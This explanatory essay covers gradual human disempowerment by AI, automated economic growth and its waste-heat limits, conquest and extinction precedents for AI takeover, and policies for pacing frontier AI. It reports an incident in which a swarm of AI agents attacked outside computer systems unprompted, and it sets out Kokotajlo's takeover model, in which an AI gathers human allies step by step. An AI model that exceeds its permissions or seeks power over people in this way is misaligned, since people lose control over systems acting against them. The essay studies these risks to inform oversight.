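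As a rough estimate, a hectare of good wheat land produces about eight tonnes of grain a year, which feeds roughly 30 people and sells for about $1,600. Closely packed solar panels on the same hectare would average about 400 kilowatts, worth about $105,000 a year at three cents per kilowatt-hour. Today the panels cost far more than the land, and deserts are cheaper than wheat fields. But if robots made panels almost for free and had already filled the deserts, a farmer might have to pay as much as $3,500 a year in rent for each person the field fed. Electricity would probably become cheaper too, which would lower the rent, but even a much lower rent would be hard for someone earning $1 a day to afford.

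Governments could also tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Binder estimates that within about a decade, an automated economy could produce enough to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, which would take more than ten times today's physical output. Such an income looks like the most dependable protection for people who own little, as long as governments want to provide it.

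### Governments that don't need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep wanting to serve people. They argue that people could lose power gradually, without any AI system seeking it. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

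A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. This has given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend political rights to them. A government funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". AI could also help the police predict and prevent protests, which have long been a last resort for people with no other influence.

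Public payments would relieve poverty but might make this problem worse. Today the government depends on its citizens' earnings. If citizens instead lived on government payments, the government would have economic leverage over them, and they would depend on its goodwill when it least needed their support.

A company whose staff reviewed every AI decision would be slower than a rival that let the AI decide, and might go out of business. The surviving companies could then use their profits to lobby against rules that protected human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after it stopped being useful to people.

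Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some of the things people need to survive. Economic statistics might give little warning, because national output could rise quickly in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track other figures, such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

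The comparison with oil states offers a mixed lesson. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil revenues, probably because it had strong democratic institutions long before it found the oil. Pensioners are another encouraging case. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Elections can evidently protect people whose work the state does not need. But pensioners also have working children who share their interests, and human soldiers and officials still carry out the result of an election. A fully automated state would have no human workers, soldiers or officials to provide that support.

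*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may fail, because disempowerment would hurt many people while they could still vote, and they might vote to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competing governments, and companies competing for customers, would find it hard to stop. They add that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

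### What speed adds

None of this requires a rapid takeoff, but a rapid one would make it harder to adjust. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed. A possible example they mention is the "China Shock", when a surge of Chinese imports into the United States around the turn of the century closed factories in many towns faster than new employers replaced them.

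The faster AI replaces workers, the fewer of them can leave by retiring. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. Employers could halve the occupation in 20 years without dismissing anyone if they didn't replace those who retired. If it shrank by half in two years, only 5% of its workers would have retired, and another 45% would have to find different work. Many of them would be retraining for jobs that AI might take before they finished. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to acquire, which would leave employers with no alternative to AI sooner.

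Cunningham and colleagues also worry that rapid change could briefly give political elites more power, which they could use to take control of institutions. A short advantage could have lasting effects, because a government can replace judges or change election rules within a few months. A country going through a two-year takeoff would have to rely on the institutions it already had, whereas Norway had generations to build ones that could withstand sudden wealth.

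### Machines that build machines

The economic argument becomes a physical one once robots can make more robots. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody can manufacture the workers to run them. Binder asks how fast an economy could grow without that limit.

The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machinery it takes to make aluminum, and how much aluminum it takes to make an aircraft. Binder replaces workers with robots and computer chips, then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can expand. Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 factory methods and no new science. That rate assumes that nearly all output goes into making more machines, whereas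 Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If the automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would still double every 20 months.

For comparison, an elephant population grows by at most about 7% a year, so it takes at least about ten years to double. The human population took more than 30 years to double even when it was growing fastest, in the 1960s.

The start would be slower, because few of the necessary factories exist. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The current supply of high-precision gears would also limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000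 a year, roughly 30 times current production.

Some tasks might be hard to automate, but Binder argues that this would matter less than people think. If humans still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had been doing the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. The person who posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, to an online forum thought Binder had shown that such explosive growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since the tables show what the machinery could do, not whether investors, voters and regulators would let it happen. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* rejects forecasts of explosive growth but still expects AI to bring a large, lasting increase in the pace of technological change.

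### Six doublings of energy use

Machines need energy, and almost all the energy that people or machines use eventually becomes heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, reflects 30% and absorbs the remaining 120,000 or so. Human energy use is therefore about one six-thousandth of the heat the planet gets from the sun.

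Six doublings would raise 20 terawatts to 1,280 terawatts, or about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 2.5 watts per square meter, compared with about 0.04 today. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that all human influences on the climate, including the cooling effect of air pollution, together added about 2.7 watts per square meter, so waste heat alone would have nearly as strong an effect. By the usual estimates of how the climate responds, this would eventually add about 2°C to whatever warming there already was.

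The time this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| How fast energy use grows | Doubling time | Time for six doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world average since 1964, about 2.1% a year | 32 years | 194 years |
| As fast as AI's electricity use in recent years, 15% a year | 4.6 years | 28 years |
| An automated economy that doubles every two years | 2 years | 12 years |
| An automated economy that doubles every year | 1 year | 6 years |

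These figures leave out the slow start and assume that energy use grows as fast as output. If machines became more efficient and needed a quarter as much energy for each product, output could double twice more before reaching the same limit. In an economy that doubled every year, that would be a delay of two years.

Growth would be unlikely to stop by itself at exactly six doublings. Two more would bring waste heat to 10 watts per square meter, nearly four times the panel's figure for all human influences. If growth somehow continued, rising temperatures would harm living things, and the planet would eventually lose its liquid water, a process that *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models for Earth-like planets. In the much more speculative *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) expects the economy to reach a limit set by heat about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence.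 *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) argues that heat would limit the size of the world economy even after it stopped emitting carbon.

Waste heat is in one respect easier to manage than carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. If people switched the machines off, the extra heat would stop at once. The oceans also take decades to warm fully, so the temperature would lag behind the heat output. This delay would give people time to act, but it would hide the danger while the machines kept multiplying.

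The calculation applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and solar power beamed down from space, which all add heat that the surface would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. But at an average of 40 watts per square meter, panels supplying 1,280 terawatts would cover 32 million square kilometers, slightly more than the area of Africa and about twice that of the world's cropland. In a simulation by Nachtrieb and Smith, where energy demand from AI keeps growing at 15% a year, solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100.

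### People, crops and wild species

Such warming would harm people who had no part in the industry that caused it. Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is too hot and humid, and a healthy adult may die after several hours in those conditions. Crops such as maize and wheat also yield less in hot summers. The owners of the machines could presumably afford air conditioning and imported food, while a farm laborer in Pakistan might have neither.

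Wild species would have trouble with the speed of the warming as well as the heat. In temperate regions the average temperature falls by roughly 1°C for every 150 kilometers toward the pole, so a species would have to move about 300 kilometers to escape 2°C of warming. Over two centuries that is 1.5 kilometers a year, which some plants and many animals could manage. Over 20 years it is 15 kilometers a year. Many birds could move that fast, but oaks, which take decades to produce their first good crop of acorns, would be left behind, along with the insects that live on them.

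Other species could also lose the protection that comes from being useful. People conserve fish stocks, forests and pollinating insects partly because they have no substitutes for them. Pueyo expects advanced technology to provide substitutes, though making them would take energy. Substitutes could help some species, because nobody would overfish the oceans if factories made something cheaper that tasted the same. But they would also remove an economic reason for keeping the oceans alive. Pueyo fears that greater efficiency would lead firms to expand production rather than use fewer resources, which would disrupt ecosystems everywhere.

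Before this point, expensive electricity could make further data centers unprofitable, and governments could limit the machines' growth by taxing heat or reserving land. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbors, and some government would allow them. Governments would have that incentive, but one whose own harvests were failing would also have a strong reason to accept limits if others did.

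Industry could also move into space. A data center in orbit uses sunlight that would have missed the Earth and releases its heat away from the ground. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centers. Nachtrieb and Smith, who works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit, call solar collection in space the obvious next step if demand keeps growing. Cooling is hard in orbit because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. At room temperature, a flat panel radiates at most about 900 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometer of radiators.

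Moving factories into space could protect the Earth if it happened early enough. But factories on the ground would have to build the first ones in space, and if industry doubled every one or two years, it could fill the land before the move was well under way. Companies would also need a reason to leave, such as cheaper energy or a law.

### Selection among AI-run firms

Competition could wear away even the protections that owners and governments wanted to keep. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. A population of AI-run firms could have all three, because the firms would follow different policies, copy the ones that worked and grow at different rates.

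Pueyo develops this argument in a thought experiment about superintelligence in an almost unregulated market. What a firm can reinvest is roughly

*retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − worn-out equipment − taxes*

Firms that keep more of their income grow faster, so competition favors those that pay less to workers, shareholders and governments. This could displace people even if nobody programs an AI system to dislike them. Pueyo expects firms with no real owners to outcompete firms that pay dividends, and expects AI systems to replace senior managers as well as other staff. People might keep some jobs, because human bodies are made of common materials while machines need scarce ones, but their wages would fall to the minimum needed to keep them alive and working.

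Faster growth speeds up this sorting. Suppose two firms earn the same return, but one reinvests all of it while the other gives a tenth to people and reinvests the rest. After ten years, the generous firm is about 5% smaller than its rival if the return is 5% a year, and 40% smaller if the return is 100% a year.

By the same arithmetic, modest generosity would cost a firm little for a long time. If two rival firms could each double every year, and one gave away 1% of its earnings, it would be only about 5% smaller than the other after ten years. By then it would be giving people nearly ten times its original annual earnings every year. Selection would become harsher once land and energy ran out, because firms could then expand only by taking them from one another.

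Pueyo's scenario also deliberately leaves out most of what restrains markets. A tax that every firm pays gives no firm an advantage, so competition need not eliminate it, at least where a government is strong enough to collect it. People also choose which AI models to train and copy, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and they can favor models that serve them. These restraints weaken if governments compete by lowering taxes or if AI systems take over choosing the models.

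If the argument is right, rich people are not safe either, because a firm that doesn't need workers will eventually not need managers or shareholders. Pueyo finds some hope in this, since the people with the most power to change the rules of the market would have their own reason to change them.

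## What past encounters between unequal groups show

AI systems have not yet displaced humanity, so writers who expect them to often argue from precedent. They usually cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, and the large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Knowing why the stronger side won helps in judging whether these cases are relevant to AI.

### Cortés and Pizarro

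Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city with more than 200,000 residents. Cortés entered the city as a guest, later took the emperor Moctezuma hostage, and lost hundreds of men when the residents drove the Spaniards out in June 1520. He returned the next year with an army of mostly local allies, and the city fell in August 1521.

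Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532, months after Atahualpa's side had won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, where the Spaniards killed at least 2,000 mostly unarmed attendants and took the emperor prisoner. They occupied Cuzco, the Inca capital, a year later.

| Event | Spaniards | Local allies | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
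| Cortés lands, April 1519 | about 500 | none yet | an empire of several million people |
| Final assault on Tenochtitlan, May 1521 | 900 to 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors |
| Capture of Atahualpa, November 1532 | 168 | few or none | 3,000 to 8,000 attendants, with an army outside the town |
| Battle for Cuzco, November 1533 | about 300 | more than 40,000 | perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 warriors |

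*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from these men's conquests that an AI system would not need godlike technology to take over the world. The Spaniards had better weapons, but their enemies could still kill them. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and the Aztecs and Incas had not.

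Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to be stronger than everyone else at once. An AI system might likewise begin by advising one side in a human conflict and end up in control of it. If so, it could start without a decisive strategic advantage and gain one along the way.

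### Was the advantage small?

Some historians dispute that the Spaniards' lead was modest. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, argues that the technological gap made an eventual European victory inevitable, though far from easy. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows rarely got through metal armor, while guns and crossbows pierced the Aztecs' cotton armor. Cortés recorded the first Spanish death of the final campaign several weeks after it began. Kokotajlo thinks metal armor mattered less than Townsend suggests, since many Spaniards swapped it for the local cotton kind.

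Ships may have mattered more to Cortés's conquest of Mexico than anything his soldiers carried. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, with men, horses and gunpowder. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He concludes that strategy and diplomacy made much of the difference. But those warriors would also have had no ships coming to resupply them, so the thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of strategy and diplomacy.

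Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, is a better example of what a small advantage can achieve. By 1513, Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand men at a time and no help from plague or civil war. Some of his enemies had more cannons, but he had better ships and did not try to conquer the empires behind the ports. The conquests of whole empires, by contrast, involved a larger lead and opponents already in turmoil.

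### Smallpox and allies

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument say that disease was the main cause of the takeovers he cites. He once added a caveat that such takeovers might require chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

Smallpox reached Mexico in spring 1520 with a second Spanish expedition. The death toll is disputed. One modern historian called the epidemic mild, while more than half the people died in most provinces according to a 16th-century text. McCaa (1994) favors a figure in between in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. A conquistador testified that the disease had killed more than a quarter of the population and shortened the fighting.

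Even after losing half their warriors, the Aztecs would have had at least 40 for every Spaniard. The epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, and it helped him largely because of who died and when. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, died after only 80 days in power. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to secure their loyalty, but his young successor had no time for this. Cortés won the towns over one by one and chose replacements for chiefs who had died.

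Smallpox was so deadly in Mexico partly because whole households fell ill together, leaving nobody to fetch water or prepare food. In Spain it mostly affected children, because nearly all adults had already had it. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, in which 6% of the patients who accepted nursing died, compared with 74% in a settlement that refused it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but care evidently helped a great deal. Later smallpox epidemics in Mexico were less deadly, partly because survivors of the first one could look after the sick. A shock can therefore do much more harm when it reaches everyone at once than when it is spread over a generation. This supports slowing a takeoff more strongly than the Spanish victory itself does.

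The role of disease in Peru is less clear. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats the arrival of smallpox in the Andes before Pizarro as well documented, and many historians blame it for the death of the emperor, which led to the civil war. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the evidence for any smallpox there before 1558 "thin and contradictory". Researchers have since recovered the virus's DNA from two people buried in northern Chile, but the two lived sometime between 1492 and 1631, according to Live Science's *500-year-old Inca mummies prove that European colonists brought devastating smallpox*. That range is too wide to show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro.

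The case that allies mattered is stronger. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that small numbers of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. In Peru, Inca resistance lasted until 1572, and one rebellion wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have lost without allies, but argues that technology kept the allies on their side. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first, then made peace and joined him after he had burned more than ten of their villages. Many allies left after a serious Spanish defeat in 1521. In Cortés's account, they returned just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Weapons, allies and disease each made the others more effective, so no one can say how much each contributed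 to the victory.

The conquests therefore support Kokotajlo's claim that a group can start with a tiny share of the world's power and still win if its opponents are divided. They give much less support to the claim that a slight technical lead is enough. They also suggest that a government would take a risk if it helped an AI system against its own rivals. Tlaxcala received privileges that other towns did not for helping the Spanish, but its population still collapsed under Spanish rule.

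### How much time Japan had

Townsend does not believe the Aztecs could have modernized as Japan did after 1868, even with better luck. They did try to adapt. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. But they could not make gunpowder, so when they captured a cannon, they sank it in the lake. They had 28 months between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital.

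Japan had decades to catch up with stronger foreign powers. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The government could not defend the capital against them, and over the next five years it signed treaties that gave foreigners their own courts and limited Japan's control over its tariffs. Reformers overthrew that government in 1868. The new government abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and hired several thousand foreign engineers, teachers and other experts. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, but did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

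Japan also had advantages the Aztecs lacked. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had brought European books for generations, and officials knew that Britain had recently beaten China. The Western powers mostly wanted trade rather than territory, and several of them were busy with wars elsewhere. They were also willing to sell Japan the ships and machines it needed to resist them.

Adapting early did not always work. Egypt began building a modern army and factories decades before Japan, but it fell deeply into debt, and Britain occupied it in 1882. Japan succeeded, then took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, so a society that catches up may become a danger to those still behind.

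If AI packs a century of technological change into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, Japan's 15 years before the change of government would shrink to 18 months, and its 42 years before the victory over China to about four years. A country might buy or copy AI systems that quickly, but it would have much more trouble rebuilding its schools, laws and army, because the people doing that work would be no faster than the Japanese of 1868. Japan could also learn everything that made its rivals powerful, but humanity as a whole could not do the same with AI, because people cannot learn to think as fast as a machine.

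### Sloths, sea cows and gorillas

The gap between humans and other animals is closer to the one that superintelligence might create. After humans arrived, Australia lost nearly 90% of its large mammal genera (groups of closely related species), and North America lost about 70%. Scientists still debate how much of this was due to climate, especially in North America, where the ice age was ending at about the same time. But ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands for some 5,000 years after they vanished from the mainland, and died out there only after people arrived. A changing climate alone doesn't easily explain that delay.

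Hunters could drive large mammals extinct without killing many of them, because large mammals breed slowly. If hunting shrank a population by 1% a year, it would halve in about 70 years and fall to a thousandth of its original size in under 700. The species could die out without any hunter intending it or seeing much change in a lifetime.

Extinction could also happen quickly. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, in the North Pacific in 1741. Fur hunters on their way to catch sea otters killed it for meat, and it was extinct by 1768.

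Africa kept most of its large mammals. A common explanation is that they evolved alongside humans and became warier as humans gradually became better hunters. Animals elsewhere first met humans who were already skilled hunters. If this is right, how quickly the gap appeared mattered as well as its size, as it did for Japan and the Aztecs.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the comparison to AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas were also ancestors of humans, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans decide. Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

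Gorillas have fared differently depending on what people nearby wanted. Grauer's gorillas, in eastern Congo, have lost more than half their population since the 1990s, partly because miners and armed groups hunted them for food. Mountain gorillas have grown from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, thanks to park rangers, vets and income from tourists. So a much more capable species can protect a weaker one if enough of its members care. But people began to care only when few mountain gorillas were left, and the gorillas had no control over whether they did.

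### Deliberate killing and side effects

Pizarro's men killed Atahualpa's attendants on purpose. Nobody in Cortés's time planned the smallpox epidemic, and the fur hunters killed sea cows for food without intending to wipe them out. Much colonial harm was neither fully intended nor accidental. A mine owner who worked people to exhaustion for silver would have preferred them to live, but accepted that many would die.

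By 1600, disease, violence and slavery had killed about 90% of the original population of the Americas, according to Live Science. Bunk's *The Empire of All Maladies* argues that blaming germs for this hides centuries of calculated warfare and theft. The historian David S. Jones adds that the common claim that Native Americans had "no immunity" conflates several explanations. They may have lacked protective genes, or the antibodies that Europeans acquired in childhood, or they may have been weakened by the hunger and exhaustion that colonization caused. Colonists could have prevented much of that hunger and exhaustion, though they had no control over genes or antibodies.

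A developer could remove all hostility from an AI system and still leave people exposed to its side effects. Most of the animals that humans have driven to extinction had done nothing to provoke them. To protect others from side effects, the stronger party must notice the harm and give up something to avoid it, as governments do when they ban mining in a gorilla reserve.

### What carries over to AI

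Such precedents can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is. Writers remember spectacular conquests and forget expeditions that starved. Kokotajlo guesses that there were half a dozen or more of these failures in the Americas. He did predict a third case like Cortés and Pizarro before he found Afonso. But all three men came from neighboring countries within about 30 years, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so the cases are not independent evidence.

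The biggest difference between these encounters and AI is that the slower side designs AI. Moctezuma could observe Cortés's forces but could not influence what Cortés wanted. AI developers choose what a model learns from, test it many times before release and can retrain it if they dislike the result. They may be able to make it care about people. Perhaps the nearest precedent is raising children, who often overtake their parents and still look after them. But children start with human brains and spend years depending on their parents, so developers cannot assume that training will produce the same attachment in a machine.

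AI systems also don't need farmland for food. They could in principle leave people most of what they live on, though a growing machine economy could still compete with people for energy and land. In another respect, people might be worse off than the Aztecs' descendants, because AI systems with capable robots would not need human workers. The Spaniards needed local people to grow food, dig silver and collect taxes, so they had a reason to keep them alive and leave many local rulers in place.

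Finally, the conquerors' technology barely changed during the conquests. A long spear that stopped a Spanish horse in June 1521 would still stop one in July, so the Aztecs could build on what they learned. If an AI system's abilities doubled every three months, they would grow more than 600-fold in the 28 months the Aztecs had, and a defense that worked at first might be useless long before the end.

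## Ways to slow the development of superintelligence

Under Bostrom's equation, people could slow a takeoff by reducing optimization power (the effort put into improving AI) or by keeping recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it) high. For years, most proposals to do this came from outside the leading companies. In 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. Anthropic also postponed a major training run. But as of early December, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law limiting the speed of AI progress.

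### Where each proposal acts

Most of the proposals reduce optimization power. A cap on training compute limits the computation used to train a single model, and reserving a minimum share of compute for safety work leaves less for making models more capable. Limiting how much of the research AI systems may do weakens the feedback in recursive self-improvement, while a waiting period only delays it.

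Fewer proposals try to keep recalcitrance high. The clearest example is a ban on research into more efficient algorithms, because AI stays hard to improve as long as nobody finds easier methods. Better security has a similar effect on rivals, who must rediscover whatever they can't steal, but it doesn't slow the company that already has the secrets.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that making companies hold finished models back from customers for longer doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the companies can keep building. The delay might give a bank time to repair its software, but the company's researchers could spend the same months using the unreleased model to build its successor.

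| Proposal | Who acts | What they measure | When it applies | How others could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on training compute | Governments | Operations used to train a model | When a planned run exceeds the cap | Chip registers and data center inspections |
| Limit on automated research | Companies or a regulator | Share of research that AI leads | When the share reaches a set level | Work logs, evaluators inside the company |
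| Waiting period | Companies or a regulator | Days since training ended | After each model that advances the frontier | Logs of what the new model worked on |
| Minimum share for safety | Companies or a regulator | Share of research compute spent on safety | All the time | Audits of compute use |
| Capability limit | Companies together, or a regulator | Test scores or prediction error | When a model reaches the limit before its safeguards are ready | Outside testing |
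| Moratorium | Governments together | Training runs, chips and research | Until agreed conditions are met | Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |

### Caps on training compute

Computing power is easier to regulate than talent or ideas. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which a regulator can count. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a month. Few companies can afford that many chips, and a building that uses so much electricity is hard to hide.

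Some laws already cover models based on the compute used to train them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、米カリフォルニア州のAI規制法案「SB 53」を支持* (2025) lists the main duties in the bill: large developers must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, report on their tests before deploying a powerful new model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. A developer that crosses either threshold has to do more testing and paperwork, but may still train a model of any size.

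A cap on compute would slow companies less than one might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, halving a company's compute would set it back about three months. A permanent freeze would slow it more, because the company would also lose all its planned growth.

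### Waiting periods between models

During a waiting period, developers do not use a new model to help build the next one. Suppose the wait lasts W days and the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does. Researchers can keep using the old model, so the wait delays them by W × (1 − 1/k) days rather than W. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45.

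A fixed waiting period slows gradual progress only a little, but it slows a runaway process much more. If the research for a new model takes four months, a seven-day wait makes it about 6% longer, but if AI has cut the research to two weeks, the wait makes it 50% longer. Like the five-second pause on the futures exchange, the wait would follow a rule that people had written in advance.

The rule would need to define what counts as a new model. If a company had to wait only after a large improvement, it could make many small ones instead and use each immediately.

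### A fixed share for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic is far from that figure. It calculated that safety work took 6% of its research and development compute in one week in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

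Raising safety research's share from 6% to a third would cut the compute left for other research by about 29%. By the rule of three months per doubling, this would delay Anthropic by only about seven weeks. Most of the benefit would have to come from the safety research itself, which would get more than five times as much compute.

A company can also promise a minimum share and not deliver it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on superintelligence a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. It dissolved the team the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Auditing the share is hard even when a company is honest, because much alignment research makes models more useful as well as safer. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, could reasonably count as safety work or capabilities work.

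### A moratorium

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signers, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want it to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or exactly what a company would have to stop doing.

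A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, tried to fill in those details in a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate was used to train GPT-4. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At normal efficiency, 16 of those chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to avoid inspection would be unlikely to exceed the limit.

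MIRI's draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. This is the part that would keep recalcitrance high, but it is much harder to enforce than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere and test it at small scale. No government has adopted the draft.

### The July letter

Company employees began to organize in the middle of 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics in the title, saw no real cause for concern. He thought that AI writing more code showed only that it is helpful.

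In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could make AI capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control them, and wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines.

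The signers had asked for the means to slow down, which people can support without agreeing on whether to use them. Their personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted to slow it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines spoke only of a possible need for coordination and hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, so a mechanism that satisfied him might not satisfy Gao. Christian Ryan of Anthropic considered an American-backed effort essential to the liberties of the free world. Edward Hughes of Inherent wanted time to learn how society changes when many people use advanced AI together.

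### Amodei's September plan

That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited this incident as one of two reasons to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

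Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, such as a well-known 2023 open letter, made little sense at the time because models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks researchers can now learn a lot from models about what goes wrong, and believes that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better argument for pacing than a general wish for more time, because it specifies what people would do with the delay.

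His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Bank supervisors in some countries already work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
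3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Without embedded evaluators, the other steps would depend on trust, though evaluators do not slow development by themselves. Anthropic immediately committed to this first step. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right" but proposed no policy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

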